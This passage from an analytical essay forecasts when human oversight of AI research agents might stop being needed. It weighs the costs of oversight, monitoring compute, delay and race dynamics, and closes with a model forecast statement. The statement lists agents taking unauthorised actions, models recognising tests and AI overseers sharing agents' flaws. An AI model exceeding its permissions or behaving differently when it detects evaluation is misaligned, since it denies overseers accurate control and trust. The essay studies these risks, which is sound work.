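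Years may also be the wrong unit for this forecast, because the need for human oversight is most likely to end when a new model arrives that is better aligned or better at overseeing, and little may change between releases. New models now arrive quickly. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and according to Infobae GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 18 November. If a company releases four generations a year, an annual chance of 10 percent equals about 2.6 percent per generation. If the chance per generation stays fixed, a different pace of releases can give a very different annual forecast.

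| Generations per year | Still needed after three years | Still needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 percent | 88 percent |
| 4 | 73 percent | 59 percent |
| 12 | 39 percent | 21 percent |

If OpenAI met its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher and a new generation followed every month, there would be about nine new generations by the end of 2028.

The table is more plausible for need in fact than for need given the evidence. Reviewers need time to study each model, and they would have one month per generation instead of three. If evidence accumulates only as fast as people can review the models, faster generations could end the need in fact sooner without ending the need given the evidence any sooner. The need can also return, because a safety case accepted for one generation may not cover the next. Oversight could stop being needed in spring 2028 and be needed again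 by that summer.

### When to keep oversight

A forecast alone does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that wrongly dropping oversight costs 1,000 units and keeping it costs 10, whether or not it was needed. Keeping it pays when

P(needed in fact) × 1,000 > 10

so it pays whenever the chance that oversight is needed exceeds 1 percent. The cautious and hopeful forecasters should make the same decision, and so should someone who is 95 percent sure that the agents are harmless. At these costs, the argument over whether the right figure is 80 or 58 percent has no practical effect.

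This test has to use the probability that oversight is in fact needed, because dropping oversight does damage only if it was preventing some. Using the 94 percent figure would count missing proof as harm. Whether oversight is needed given the evidence is closer to the test's result. With these losses, the evidence justifies dropping oversight once it puts the probability that oversight is in fact needed below 1 percent.

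Keeping oversight may cost much more than 10 units. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 a day at list prices in October, so monitoring them at that rate would cost about $480 a day. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. OpenAI also expects people to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. The company wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays".

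Delay also postpones whatever good the research would have done. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and very advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching such a system then increases their life expectancy if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies

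(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

That result compares launching immediately with never launching. A company deciding whether to keep oversight is usually choosing between launching now and launching somewhat later, and caution is much easier to justify in that choice. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of them die each year, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about one-fortieth of its current value. If that chance is 80 percent, one more year of oversight has to raise it to about 82 percent. For a three-month delay, an increase of about half a percentage point is enough. Bostrom also finds that for many inputs it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

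His calculation counts only people who already exist. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to a discussion forum, he stressed that an overall judgement would also depend on other important factors. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept longer delays, because the loss from extinction would be far greater than 40 years per person. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and requiring more openness from AI companies, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

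Caution may also put a company at a competitive disadvantage, which Carlsmith argued will happen if safety measures are expensive and companies don't coordinate. A company could then keep its own agents under control and still be harmed by a rival's. The table below assumes that a careless rival taking the lead would also cause a loss of 1,000 units.

| What keeping oversight costs | Total | Worth keeping if the chance of need exceeds |
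|---|---|---|
| Direct costs of 10 | 10 | 1 percent |
| The same, plus 40 for delayed benefits | 50 | 5 percent |
| The same, plus a 10-point rise in the chance that a careless rival leads | 150 | 15 percent |
| The same, but with a 60-point rise | 650 | 65 percent |

The two forecasters choose differently only in the last row, where the cautious one, at 80 percent, would keep oversight and the hopeful one, at 58 percent, would drop it. For that row to apply, a company would have to believe that oversight very often decides who leads. That is hard to reconcile with an effect like the 20 percent above, though long pauses could have a larger one.

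Every company can argue that keeping oversight would let its rivals get ahead. If they all drop oversight for that reason, nobody gains a lead and all of them take the risk. A company that kept oversight alone would lose ground, but most of that disadvantage would disappear if companies slowed down together. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by the leading laboratories with government measures that change incentives and make it easier to monitor what companies do. Under an agreement like that, a lower probability that oversight is necessary would be enough to justify keeping it.

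Weak oversight also raises the threshold. If oversight costs 10 units and people would prevent only a tenth of the 1,000-unit loss, the threshold rises from 1 to 10 percent.

### A model statement of the forecast

A complete forecast lists the reasons separately from the claim, so readers can replace an input they disagree with. It leaves out recommendations because readers who accept the same probability can face different consequences. The statement below uses the cautious inputs, adjusted for correlation and other routes.

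| Part of the forecast | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | No independent public body will have accepted a safety case for AI agents doing month-long research projects without human oversight |
| Date | 31 December 2028, forecast made in December 2026 |
| Probability | 87 percent; about 74 percent for the separate claim that oversight will be needed in fact |
| Main reasons | Agents still take unauthorised actions, models often recognise tests, and AI overseers may share the agents' flaws |
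| What would lower it | A public body accepts a safety case for unsupervised week-long projects. If this is three times as likely when the claim is false, the forecast falls to about 69 percent |
| What would raise it | An agent causes serious harm in ordinary research with all standard safeguards running. If this is twice as likely when the claim is true, the forecast rises to about 93 percent |
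| Next revision | After each new generation of models, or after six months if none appears |
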